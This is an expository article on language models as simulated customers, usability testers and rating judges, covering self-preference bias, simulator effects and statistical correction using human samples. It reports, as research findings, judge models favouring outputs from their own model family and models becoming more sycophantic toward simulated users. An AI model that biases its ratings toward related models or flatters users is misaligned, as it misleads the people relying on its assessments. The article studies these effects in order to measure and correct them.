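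Suppose Claude gives Claude agents 5.5 and GPT-5.5 gives them 4.2, a gap of 1.3. If the two judges give the other agents 4.50 and 3.95, a gap of 0.55, the family effect is 1.3 minus 0.55, or 0.75. The measured effect was 0.75 for these judges and 0.67 for an older pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the whole effect to Claude favouring its relatives, but the subtraction would give the same figure if GPT-5.5 had underrated Claude agents or overrated the OpenAI agents in the other group. The subtraction also corrects for one model rating consistently lower than the other, but not for one using more of the scale. The best agent in the study was a Claude model. If Claude agents were generally better and Claude Opus used more of the scale, it would rate them higher relative to GPT-5.5 without favouring them. The 0.75 is therefore probably an upper limit on Claude's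 own bias.

Neither result measures satisfaction as a customer would report it. The 0.75 comes from judges in the supervisor role, which prioritizes company policy and task resolution. A simulated customer writes half of the conversation and then answers in character. It may be instructed to be impatient or hard to please, which could outweigh a preference for familiar prose. Nobody appears to have varied the model families of both the rater and the product on satisfaction questions, so there is no direct evidence that this step of the argument holds for digital twins.

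Researchers could test for this distortion by building three shopping assistants with the same catalogue, instructions and layout but different models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. People would shop with one of the assistants and rate both the product and the conversation. Each model would then rate the record of every session, and would also simulate each shopper using all three assistants. If self-preference carries over to these ratings, each model should rate its own assistant higher, relative to people's ratings, than it rates the other two, after adjusting for the model's overall severity.

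Having the models rate people's sessions would show whether they favour text from their own model. The twins' own sessions would show what happens in practice, when the rater also shapes the conversation. Rewriting the assistants' replies in a uniform style for a third set of sessions would show whether style is the cause. It also matters to ask about the product and the conversation separately, because there is no obvious reason for a preference for an assistant's prose to affect the rating of a jacket.

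The study would need to be several times larger than the Rufus study. If the difference between two raters' scores for the same session has a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a family effect of 0.2 points with 80% probability takes about 250 sessions per assistant. A cheaper first step would be to have Claude and GPT-5.5 each rate all of Bodhwani and colleagues' roughly 3,700 conversations, using the shopper's questions instead of the supervisor's. At a few cents each, that would cost a few hundred dollars at most, but it would still lack customers' own ratings.

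### When a small bias changes the decision

Suppose people rate assistant A 4.1 out of 5 and assistant B 4.2. A company uses a model related to A as the rater, and apart from self-preference, the model rates exactly as people do.

| Rater | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.1 | 4.2 | B leads by 0.1 |
| Model that adds 0.2 to its relative | 4.3 | 4.2 | A leads by 0.1 |
| Model that subtracts 0.2 from its relative | 3.9 | 4.2 | B leads by 0.3 |

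The generous rater picks the wrong assistant. The harsh rater picks the right one but makes its lead look three times as large as it is, which might persuade the company to make an expensive switch that few customers would notice.

A bias of 0.2 is plausible for a judge of writing. Popov's result for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, is equivalent to 0.22 on the scale used here. Bodhwani and colleagues' result of 0.75 is equivalent to 0.5 if their scale ran from 1 to 7.

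Range compression makes a bias more dangerous. If the rater keeps only a share *k* of the true difference between products, a bias *s* towards A reverses the order whenever:

*s* > *k* × (B − A)

With a *k* of 0.35, B's lead shrinks to 0.035 points, and a bias of 0.04 is enough to reverse it.

A test with people would rarely have detected B's lead either. If ratings vary as much as they did among the Rufus shoppers, a company would need about 1,300 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Few companies run tests that large with people, but they can with simulated users, and a bias too small to detect in an ordinary study may then be statistically significant.

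The same conversion limits what self-preference could explain in the Rufus study. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model than the twins' Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored its own writing 0.28 points too low on Popov's ten-point scale, which is 0.11 points out of 5. That bias would account for about a fifth of the 0.53-point gap if Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared it, Claude wrote all of Rufus's replies, and the bias carried over in full to the chosen product.

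AI judges are fairly reliable when products differ widely, but they have trouble with close pairs, whichever company made them. Bodhwani and colleagues compared the judges' ranking of the 25 agents with how often each agent had completed its tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse of two agents higher in less than 1% of pairs when their success rates differed widely, but in 31% of pairs when the rates were within ten percentage points. Self-preference can't be the main reason for the 31%, because GPT-5.4 was wrong about as often on close pairs (30%) and GPT-5.5 more often (39%), and averaging all four judges didn't help.

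Bias can affect whether an agent meets a pass mark even when the ranking is right. If a company releases any agent that averages at least 5 out of 7, and its judge adds 0.75 to the scores of related models, an agent that deserves 4.3 will get 5.05 and pass.

### The simulator effect is something else

Changing the model in a test can have large effects that could be mistaken for favouritism. Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o serve customers in 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

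| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% (3.3) |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% (1.2) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% (1.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% (3.5) |

A company could easily mistake a rise of nearly nine points for an improvement in its agent. But τ-bench measured task success with an automatic check, not with ratings from the simulated customers. The GPT-4o agent also did no better with GPT-4o as its customer than with most of the others, so using the same model for both roles doesn't seem to have helped.

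More likely, some models are easier to help when they play the customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may explain its requests more clearly, or it may have seen the tasks in training, a possibility Seshadri and colleagues raise. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it comes from three runs per model and is the largest of six possible comparisons.

Simulated users can also change how the product behaves. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated when they talked to simulated users than when they talked to people, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. Even an unbiased rater would then be rating a conversation that a real user would not have had.

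Seshadri and colleagues also had people do 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages were close, but there were larger differences in both directions when tasks were grouped by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this is expected because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five runs of each. If the agent failed all five partly through bad luck, it would usually do better in further runs, whether the customers were simulated or real.

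Chance in the sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a single simulated customer would not have shown that gap, even with a model from a different family.

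### Four kinds of test

Self-preference is least worrying when a company compares two versions of an assistant that run on the same model. If the rater adds 0.2 to both scores, the difference between them stays the same. Self-preference can still matter if the versions write differently. Suppose version A uses the model's usual style, with headings and a cheerful summary, and version B has instructions to answer in one plain sentence. A rater related to that model may prefer A because the style is familiar. The same could happen if version B runs on a newer model from the same developer, because the rater may be more closely related to one model than to the other.

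Self-preference is most likely to distort tests that compare assistants running on rival models. Amazon's engineers describe choosing the best model for each type of query, and any company that uses a judge model for such a choice has to consider which candidate the judge is related to. The obvious remedy is an unrelated judge, but the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 show that a judge from a different developer may not be neutral. Using two judges, one related to each candidate, is more informative. If Claude and GPT both give the GPT-based assistant the higher score, favouritism can't easily explain Claude's score. If each gives its own relative the higher score, the company has learned little about the assistants and should ask people. Averaging the two judges' scores cancels the bias only if both favour their relatives equally, and in the complaint-handling study GPT-5 favoured its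 relatives much less than the other judges did.

In a test of an AI assistant against ordinary search, only the assistant's side contains much generated text. As in Epoch AI's tests, a rater may favour model-written prose whichever company's model wrote it. The Rufus study tested this directly, but it contradicts itself about whether the twins or the people preferred the assistant more. A stronger preference among the twins could also come from the simplified pages they saw, since search results depend more on pictures than a chatbot's replies do. To isolate the effect of generated prose, a company could also test an assistant that gives the same recommendations in replies written by people.

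Self-preference can't affect how a model judges a conventional interface, such as a booking form or a settings menu, unless a model wrote the interface's text. If the agent on Recreation.gov judged the date picker too harshly, the more likely causes are general severity or its own trouble operating the control. But if a company has a model write two versions of its help pages and another model from the same family choose between them, the test compares rival texts, even though the product has no chatbot.

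## What simulated testers reproduce in usability tests

Most usability tests are about interfaces such as booking forms rather than chatbots, and they measure more than satisfaction. Researchers also ask people how demanding a task was, which of several designs they prefer and where they would click first, and they watch for problems that nobody thought to ask about. There is less evidence on whether simulated users can stand in for people in this other work. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro reviewed 12 peer-reviewed papers, most of which tried to replicate psychology experiments or surveys. Only one was about user-experience research, and it covered interviews, so none tested the numbers that a usability study produces, though a handful of other studies do.

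### Usability and workload scores

The agent that gave Recreation.gov a System Usability Scale score of 55 varied widely in its ratings of how easy each step was. It gave eight of its 14 steps a 6 or 7 out of 7, five a 1 or 2, and one a 3. It rated the group-size control as low as the date picker. The agent wrote that one control was clearly visible but that "the lack of response creates a total block". The site may have been broken, or the agent's clicks may not have registered the way a person's would. Having one person try the same control could have shown which. Tan and colleagues conclude that their system finds problems "consistent with human findings", although they never compared its results with those of human testers.

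Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison for workload in *Synthetic TLX*. They had 162 people each do one of three jobs: draft an email using details from an attachment, buy items from a mock online shop, or solve a mystery by asking a chatbot for clues. Each person did their job three times, with different scenarios. One version was plain, one made the task itself more complex (for example, by requiring an address check before checkout), and one made the design worse (for example, by showing product names only when the cursor was over the picture). After each version, people filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

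Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks under four sets of instructions. Its ratings were closest to people's when it had to imagine being a person and actually do the task, using screenshots of the shop rather than its code. The table shows the average totals for that set-up. Each total is the sum of six ratings, so the maximum is 600.

| Task and rater | Plain version | More complex task | Worse design |
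|---|---|---|---|
| Email, people | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email, model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Shop, people | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Shop, model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot, people | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot, model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

Kuo and colleagues emphasise the correlation with people's ratings, which reached 0.834 on the chatbot task. But they calculated it across all six kinds of rating at once, so a forecaster who knew only that desk work takes more mental than physical effort might also do well. Comparing total scores removes this advantage, and the model's results look much worse.

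The model's totals were far too low for two of the three tasks, averaging less than a third of people's for the email and about 40% for the chatbot, but they were nearly right for the shop. As a result, the model reversed the order of the tasks, rating the shop the most demanding when people found it by far the least demanding. A team using the model to decide which part of its product needed simplifying would have started with the part people found easiest.

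The model did better within each task. In all three, it rated both altered versions as more demanding than the plain one, as people did. It was less good at judging which change was worse. In the shop, people rated the bad design 42 points above the complex task, while the model rated it 34 points below. The model also reversed people's order in the email task, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, but people's ratings there differed by only 9 points, which could be chance. The model's comments on the shop never mentioned the hidden product names, which may be why it underrated how demanding the bad design was.

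Kuo and colleagues conclude that an agent may be able to compare a website before and after a change, but not compare two different changes. They made every altered version harder to use, so a model that reports extra workload after any change would have passed. Before using an agent even for before-and-after comparisons, a team also needs to test what it reports after a change that makes no difference to people.

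The model's scores also varied much less than people's. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 140 points for people's totals on the plain email and about 10 for the model's. Some of this difference is expected, because the 54 simulated participants were repeated runs of one model with the same generic instructions. But such a narrow spread makes errors look like firm findings. When the model simulated a person but read only the shop's code, it rated the complex version 79 points above the badly designed one (p < 0.001), whereas people rated the complex version 42 points lower.

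### Which design, and where to click

Design teams often settle arguments with a preference test, in which people see two or more designs, pick one and say why. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, obtained 29 such tests, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices in total, from companies that use the research platform UXtweak. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same images and questions. In the main set-up, the model received a description of the whole audience and answered for 20 imaginary members at a time.

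The design that got the most votes from GPT-4.1 was also people's top choice in 53% of the comparisons, and GPT-5.2 matched people in 65%. GPT-4.1's votes covered about 2.6 designs per comparison. If about that many were on offer, guessing would have been right roughly 40% of the time, so both models did better than chance. But a company that followed GPT-5.2 would have picked a design other than people's top choice about one time in three.

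That is a little harsh on the models, because two groups of real people would also sometimes disagree when designs are nearly tied. Kuric and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Their conclusion that the newer model was no improvement is also too strong, because with 78 choices, a 12-point difference is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of more than 25 points.

The models also spread their votes too evenly. On a scale where 0 means everyone picks the same design and 1 means an even split, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93 and people averaged 0.86. A simulated test will therefore tend to make a team's designs look about equally good when real users have a favourite. The team may then choose the one it already liked.

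Adding details about the real participants, such as age, education and personality, made no clear difference. Simulating people one at a time made the results much worse. The distribution of votes then differed significantly from people's in 91% of choices, up from 44%, because nearly all the simulated participants picked the same design. This is a bad sign for digital twins, although the twins in the Rufus study had much richer profiles.

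*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, covers first-click tests. In these tests, participants see a picture of a page and a goal, such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. The study used 12 real tests with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The models couldn't point accurately to a spot on the image, so the researchers also gave them a list of labelled areas to choose from.

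GPT-4.1's most-clicked area matched people's in 71% of tasks. This measure doesn't show whether the model reproduces people's mistakes, which companies largely run these tests to find. Suppose 60 of 100 people click the right menu and 25 click a banner that isn't a link. A simulation that puts 92 clicks on the menu and one on the banner would match people's most-clicked area but miss the problem with the banner.

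In the real tests, people's clicks covered an average of 9.0 areas per task, while GPT-4.1's covered 5.4. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's clicks on a task usually went to a single area whose label was related to the task's wording. People also clicked on banners and on labels that resembled the right one but meant something else, which GPT-4.1 mostly didn't do. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks a bit more widely, but they didn't match people's any better.

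Under nearly the same instructions, GPT-4.1 spread its votes between designs more evenly than people did but concentrated its clicks more, so a team can't assume that simulated participants always agree with each other too much. Kuric and colleagues suggest that the model treats a first click as a question with a correct answer, and a preference as a matter of taste.

GPT-4.1's answers to the rating questions that followed the clicks look more like the habitual answers described earlier. It produced a similar, mildly positive set of ratings whatever the question was about, whereas people were nearly unanimous on some tasks and divided on others. As a result, the share of simulated participants who gave the top rating varied much less from question to question (standard deviation 9 percentage points) than the share of people who did (23 points).

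All three researchers work for UXtweak, which sells tools for testing designs with people. The test data are confidential, so nobody else can check the results. The results barely changed across three trial runs, but the researchers tested only two OpenAI models, which newer ones have since replaced. They argue that the faults are built into language models and will persist unless developers explicitly deal with them, but they can't test that prediction with only two models.

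### Customers who lose interest

Participants in a usability test usually have to pretend to want something. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines whether simulated customers change their minds as real customers can. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent chats with parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

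Chen gave a model the real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the parent's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The main test used 374 conversations, with Claude playing the parent. On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 higher for parents who didn't. For example, where a real parent wrote "busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

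Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The last column of the table is the average of Chen's figures for the two groups, weighted by their actual shares, 72% and 28%.

| Instructions to the simulated customer | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Error for all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| May lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

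Chen argues that the new instructions only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. The gap between the groups barely changed (0.30 before, 0.29 after), which Chen takes as proof that prompting can't fix the problem.

However, a perfect simulator would also produce a gap. Of 100 customers whose conversations have been identical so far, half might be about to write "busy" and leave, and the other half to ask the price and buy. A simulator given only the conversation should write "busy" half the time for each of them. Its replies will then seem too keen compared with those of the real non-buyers, who all wrote "busy", and too reluctant compared with those of the buyers. The gap would close only if the simulator were also told who was going to buy.

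The second row of the table shows that pattern, with errors in opposite directions that nearly cancel out. Chen's results therefore fit a more hopeful reading, in which a simulated customer is too eager by default and a few sentences of instruction largely correct the average. They don't prove that reading either, since the second row is based on only 200 conversations and an average can be right for the wrong reasons.

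Chen also compared real and simulated customers without sorting them by what they did later. After the sales agent made a pitch, 45% of real customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. A company that tests its sales agent on simulated customers like these will conclude that pitching works much better than it does. This is a more specific version of the "easy mode" that Zhou and colleagues found in customer service. Chen reports this result only for the standard instructions, so it is unclear whether allowing simulated customers to lose interest would fix this too.

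These results are about the next message in a conversation, so they don't show how many simulated customers would have paid. No person checked the second model's labels for the messages. Parents choosing a matchmaker also may not behave much like people buying a jacket.

### Finding problems

Scores and choices matter less early in a project, when a team mainly wants a list of things to fix. The team can get that list without users through heuristic evaluation, in which experts check an interface against general principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had GPT-4 do this from screenshots of a flat-rental app and a language-learning app. Five freelance experts also evaluated each app.

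To score them, the researchers combined the findings of GPT-4, the experts and five trained research assistants into a master list for each app, then marked the entries they didn't consider problems.

| | GPT-4 | Five experts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the rental app (of 133) | 97 | 76 |
| Problems found in the language app (of 113) | 87 | 71 |
| False alarms, both apps | 95 | 9 |
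| Visual design problems found, both apps (of 40) | 32 | 16 |
| Problems across several screens found, both apps (of 13) | 6 | 11 |

GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the problems, while the experts together found 57% and 63%. A single expert found less than a fifth. But about a third of the separate issues GPT-4 reported were false alarms, compared with 6% of the experts'. For example, GPT-4 criticised the Wi-Fi icon at the top of the screen, which belongs to the phone, not the app. It was also weaker on problems that only show up when comparing screens, such as an app that uses "courses", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently.

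The instructions may explain both the high score and the false alarms. The researchers told GPT-4 to find at least two problems for each of the ten principles, so it had to report at least 20 per task whether or not they existed. The experts' instructions, as the paper quotes them, had no such quota. Scoring against the master list also favours whoever reports the most, because every minor flaw that only GPT-4 noticed and the researchers accepted counted as a problem the experts had missed. More than half of the problems on the two lists (142 of 246) were cosmetic, but GPT-4 also found more of the other 104 (74, against the experts' 62). Of the 14 most serious problems, the experts found ten and GPT-4 found nine.

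Nobody watched people use either app, so a "problem" is something the researchers agreed broke a principle, and it may never have bothered a user. The study supports using GPT-4 as an extra reviewer that is good at spotting layout problems, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict what users will have trouble with.

*UXAgent* comes closer to a test with users because its simulated shoppers operate a website. In the trial, 60 of them had to buy a jacket from a mock online store. Forty-five did, at an average of $57.50, and the rest gave up. Five user-experience researchers then each spent about 40 minutes with the simulated shoppers' recordings, statistics and written thoughts, as if planning a study of the store. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the data 3.0 for realism, 3.4 for helpfulness and 3.6 for trustworthiness. They liked interviewing the simulated shoppers best and rated that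 feature 4.8.

The most convincing benefit of simulated shoppers was in checking the study design, which doesn't require them to behave realistically. One researcher noticed that the planned study counted people's actions without recording their type, and proposed fixing that before anyone recruited participants.

Another researcher's experience shows how easily the method can mislead. Simulated non-binary shoppers had bought less often than simulated men and women, and the researcher wondered whether the store had too few unisex jackets. The records included a non-binary shopper who had searched for a unisex jacket, opened a page for a women's jacket and left without buying. The paper treats this as proof of the hypothesis, but the shopper was a language model's portrayal of a non-binary person, and there were no human shoppers to compare it with. The store's range would be easy to check,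 but the records can't show whether real non-binary customers leave because of it. The same researcher also looked for a pattern among shoppers named Jake, a name the software had assigned at random.

### What a team can do with the results

Most people who build these tools don't propose replacing participants. Kuo and colleagues want to improve designs before testing them with people, so that studies can "focus expensive participant time on mature designs". One researcher who tried *UXAgent* said it is hard to find even five or ten people for a pilot study, let alone 60. Simulated testers also don't tire. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the experts found fewer problems as they moved from one task to the next, while GPT-4's results held steady. Over three months, GPT-4 kept finding about 70% of the problems in one app and 75% in the other.

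Simulated testers can save less money than they seem to. Zhong and colleagues cite a cost of $10,000 to $50,000 for a usability study with five participants, but their own experts charged $30 each, or $150 per app. If a designer needs a few hours to remove GPT-4's false alarms and repetitions, hiring the experts may be cheaper.

The strongest case against simulated testers comes from Kuric and colleagues, who argue that the testers' mistakes look like findings. In the first-click study, simulated participants complained about the loading speed of a still image. When a task mentioned a family, some praised an ordinary web page as "family-friendly". Those mistakes are easy to spot, but a sensible-sounding remark about cluttered navigation is harder to dismiss, even if no real participant would have made it. Kuric and colleagues think that piloting a study with simulated participants is sounder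 than replacing people with them, but they expect the same faults when a team asks whether people will understand a question.

The objection is much stronger for some results than for others. If a simulated tester reports that a button does nothing or that a survey question is missing, a developer can press the button or a researcher can read the survey, and ruling out a false alarm takes a few minutes. But if it reports that 65% of users will prefer the blue version, or that the workload is 57 out of 600, the only way to check is to run the study that the simulation was supposed to replace.

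A test that finds no problems is just as hard to check, and teams are more likely to believe it. In the first-click tests, the model tended to choose the area whose label matched the wording of the task. Designers usually write both the labels and the task, so the model will often take the route they had in mind, even in designs where real users get lost. Better task-solving skills won't necessarily help. Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, found a tension between pursuing a goal efficiently and behaving like a particular user. They propose a system in which one part operates the website and another decides what this user would try. Until somebody shows that such a system gets lost where people do, a simulated tester that finishes a task shows that the task is possible, which is useful to know but far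 from enough to show that the design is usable.

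## Correcting model ratings with a small human sample

Researchers can sometimes check a model's ratings against a small sample of human ratings instead of repeating the whole study with people. Suppose a store has logs of 2,000 conversations with its shopping assistant, and 50 of those customers have rated their own satisfaction. A judge model can rate all 2,000 conversations. The store can then use the 50 with both ratings as a calibration sample to estimate the model's average error and correct its average for all 2,000.

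This correction helps most when there are many sessions but few human ratings, as in a live product. It saves little in a usability test with recruited participants, because the session is the expensive part and participants need only another minute or two to complete the survey.

### The formula

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, called prediction-powered inference, in the journal *Science* in 2023. In its basic form:

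corrected average = model's average over all *N* sessions + average of (human rating − model rating) over the *n* sessions that both rated

Suppose the model's ratings average 3.97 over all 2,000 conversations. In the calibration sample of 50 conversations, customers' ratings average 4.40 and the model's average 3.90, a difference of 0.50. Adding this difference to the model's overall average gives a corrected average of 3.97 + 0.50 = 4.47. That is slightly above the customers' 4.40 because the model rated the sample 0.07 below its overall average, which suggests that those conversations went a little worse than usual.

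*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no judgements that this estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. The judge's quality affects the precision instead:

standard error² = *s*ₘ² ÷ *N* + (*s*ₕ² + *s*ₘ² − 2*r* *s*ₕ *s*ₘ) ÷ *n*

Here *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ are the standard deviations of the human and model ratings, and *r* is the correlation between them. The part in brackets is the variance of the difference between human and model ratings. With the standard deviations from the Rufus study (0.91 for people and 0.59 for the model) and a correlation of 0.65, the two terms are 0.0002 and 0.0096, and the standard error is 0.099. With the 50 customers' ratings alone, the standard error would be 0.91 ÷ √50 = 0.129. Reaching 0.099 without the model would take about 85 customers, so using the model's ratings reduces the standard error as much as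 adding about 35 customers would.

At a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.139, and the store's estimate would be more precise without the model's ratings, because subtracting a rating that is only weakly correlated with the customer's adds noise. With these standard deviations, the model's ratings start to help at a correlation of about 0.33.

The store can avoid this loss by giving the model less weight, which means multiplying every model rating by the same number, *λ*, in both parts of the formula. The best *λ* is about *r* × *s*ₕ ÷ *s*ₘ, which is close to 1 when the correlation *r* is 0.65 and about 0.3 when *r* is 0.2.

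| Correlation with customers' ratings | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Worth in customers, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.129 | 0.129 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 52 |
| 0.65 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 85 |
| 0.85 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 169 |

A weight above 1 stretches the ratings of a model that uses too little of the scale. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that a simple rescaling of this kind seemed to provide much of the available gain in precision on two public benchmarks of language models.

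Rating more sessions soon stops helping. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the last column of the table:

worth in customers = *n* ÷ [1 − *r*² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)]

At a correlation of 0.65, adding the model's ratings to those of the 50 customers gives the precision of 73 customers if the model rates 200 sessions, 85 if it rates 2,000 and 87 if it rates an unlimited number. Arawjo recommends, based on simulations, aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge below 0.2. GPT-4.1's estimates for customer-care chats would just meet the 0.4 target, with an *r*² of 0.42. The models that rated coding sessions had an *r*² of 0.05 at most, so adding their ratings to those of 50 programmers would give the precision of fewer than 53 programmers.

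Tests on real ratings suggest that the gains are often small. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers scored how a manager would view each response, from 1 to 9. Twenty-nine set-ups gave lower ratings than the workers on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.23 points lower. Calibration removed almost all of this average error, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings (a correlation of 0.29). With a tuned weight, the corrected estimates varied 0.96 to 1.02 times as much as estimates from the workers' ratings alone. Only one worker rated each response, so part of the unexplained variation is probably workers' own inconsistency, but real customers' ratings have the same problem.

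Lyu and Thompson also replaced the judges with a constant fitted to the same human ratings. The constant matched the overall share of acceptable responses about as well as the calibrated judges did, so a correct average after calibration isn't evidence that the model contributed anything.

### Averages and percentages

Many companies report the percentage of satisfied customers instead of an average rating, and correcting the average doesn't correct the percentage. One judge in the workplace study, GPT-OSS-120B, rated responses only 0.12 points too high on average. But its scores clustered near the cut-off for an acceptable response, so it rated 78.4% of responses acceptable, while the workers rated 61.1% acceptable. A company that reports a percentage should convert both the model and human ratings to "satisfied" or "not satisfied" before applying the correction.

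Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different formula for yes-or-no ratings. It depends on how often the judge recognises a satisfied customer (*q*₁) and how often it recognises a dissatisfied one (*q*₀):

corrected share = (share the judge calls satisfied + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In their main example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. If 60% of customers are satisfied, the judge correctly counts 54% of all customers as satisfied and wrongly adds another 12%, for a total of 66%. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.60, the true share. If 90% are satisfied, the judge's total is only 84%. The judge overestimates satisfaction when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. This is the same pattern as range compression, although the judge's error rates stay the same throughout.

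Prediction-powered inference can make the estimate worse when the calibration sample isn't typical. Suppose 90% of a store's customers are satisfied, but the store picks a sample in which half are dissatisfied so that it can see plenty of failures. The judge rates 60% of the sample as satisfied when the true figure is 50%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts ten points. This lowers the judge's figure for all customers from 84% to 74%, further from the true 90%. The formula from Lee and colleagues still gives 90%, as long as the judge is as accurate on satisfied customers in the sample as on satisfied customers overall, and likewise for dissatisfied customers.

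This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the judge is equally accurate on satisfied and dissatisfied customers, their results imply that it must be right about 85% of the time to beat asking the same number of people when customers are evenly split, and about 93% of the time when 90% are satisfied. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A store that can sample customers at random is therefore usually better off using prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight.

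### Comparing two designs

Some errors don't need correcting when a team only wants to know which of two designs is better. Suppose a model's ratings are *c* points too low and keep only a share *k* of the differences between products. The model's difference between designs A and B is then:

(*k* × B − *c*) − (*k* × A − *c*) = *k* × (B − A)

The constant error cancels and compression only shrinks the gap, so the order can change only if the model's error differs between the designs.

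Arawjo gives an example of model ratings producing a false result. Six language models graded 860 essays by students learning English, and their average scores differed significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.0002). Trained human graders had scored every essay and found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another, even though their agreement with the human graders looked good, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arawjo used 30 human-graded essays per topic to correct each topic's scores separately, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

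A store comparing two assistants therefore needs customer ratings of both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises against using one calibration sample for several models by default.

### When a correction stops being valid

A correction applies only to sessions like the ones in the calibration sample. Drawing sessions at random is the safest way to choose that sample, but customers decide whether to answer a survey. In the customer-service data described earlier, GPT-4.1's estimates were much lower for customers who never answered than for those who did. A correction based only on customers who answer may be wrong for the rest, so the store should invite customers at random and follow up with those who don't reply.

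The store also has to choose the judge's prompt using sessions outside the sample of 50. If it adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with these 50 customers, the judge's error on them will be smaller than its error on the other 1,950 sessions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per product version and treats 15 as the minimum.

After a change to the model, the prompt, the product or the user group, the store needs a new sample. In the workplace study, average errors ranged from 3.23 points too low to 1.24 too high, depending on the model and prompt. One fine-tuned model rated responses 1.21 points too high when it scored them one at a time, and 0.65 too low when it scored several together after seeing examples. A correction based on the first method would have made the second method's scores less accurate. A new version of the product can also change the error, as different essay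 topics did.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether a correction carries over to new groups of people. Six models answered 60 opinion-survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. For each answer option, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, leaving about two thirds of it uncorrected.

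### Why a digital twin is harder to correct

A judge model rates the same session as the person, but a digital twin rates its own session, so the gap between its rating and the person's reflects both how the model rates and how well it shops. If the store improves the assistant's recommendations, the twins may find better jackets, and the old correction will then be too large.

Giving the twin more information about the person doesn't make the sessions the same. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had models replay real users' sessions, using the original opening message and a profile of the user's goals, requirements and habits. The agent could still reply differently or produce different work, and the original session then no longer showed what the user would have said next.

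Prediction-powered inference can still use twins in principle, if the store treats each twin's rating as a prediction of the rating its own person would give. Arawjo notes that this requires basing each simulated user on a real participant, and that researchers need to validate it separately. A simulated user with a made-up persona doesn't correspond to anyone in the calibration sample, so its ratings can't predict which participants were more satisfied, and the correction only returns the human average.

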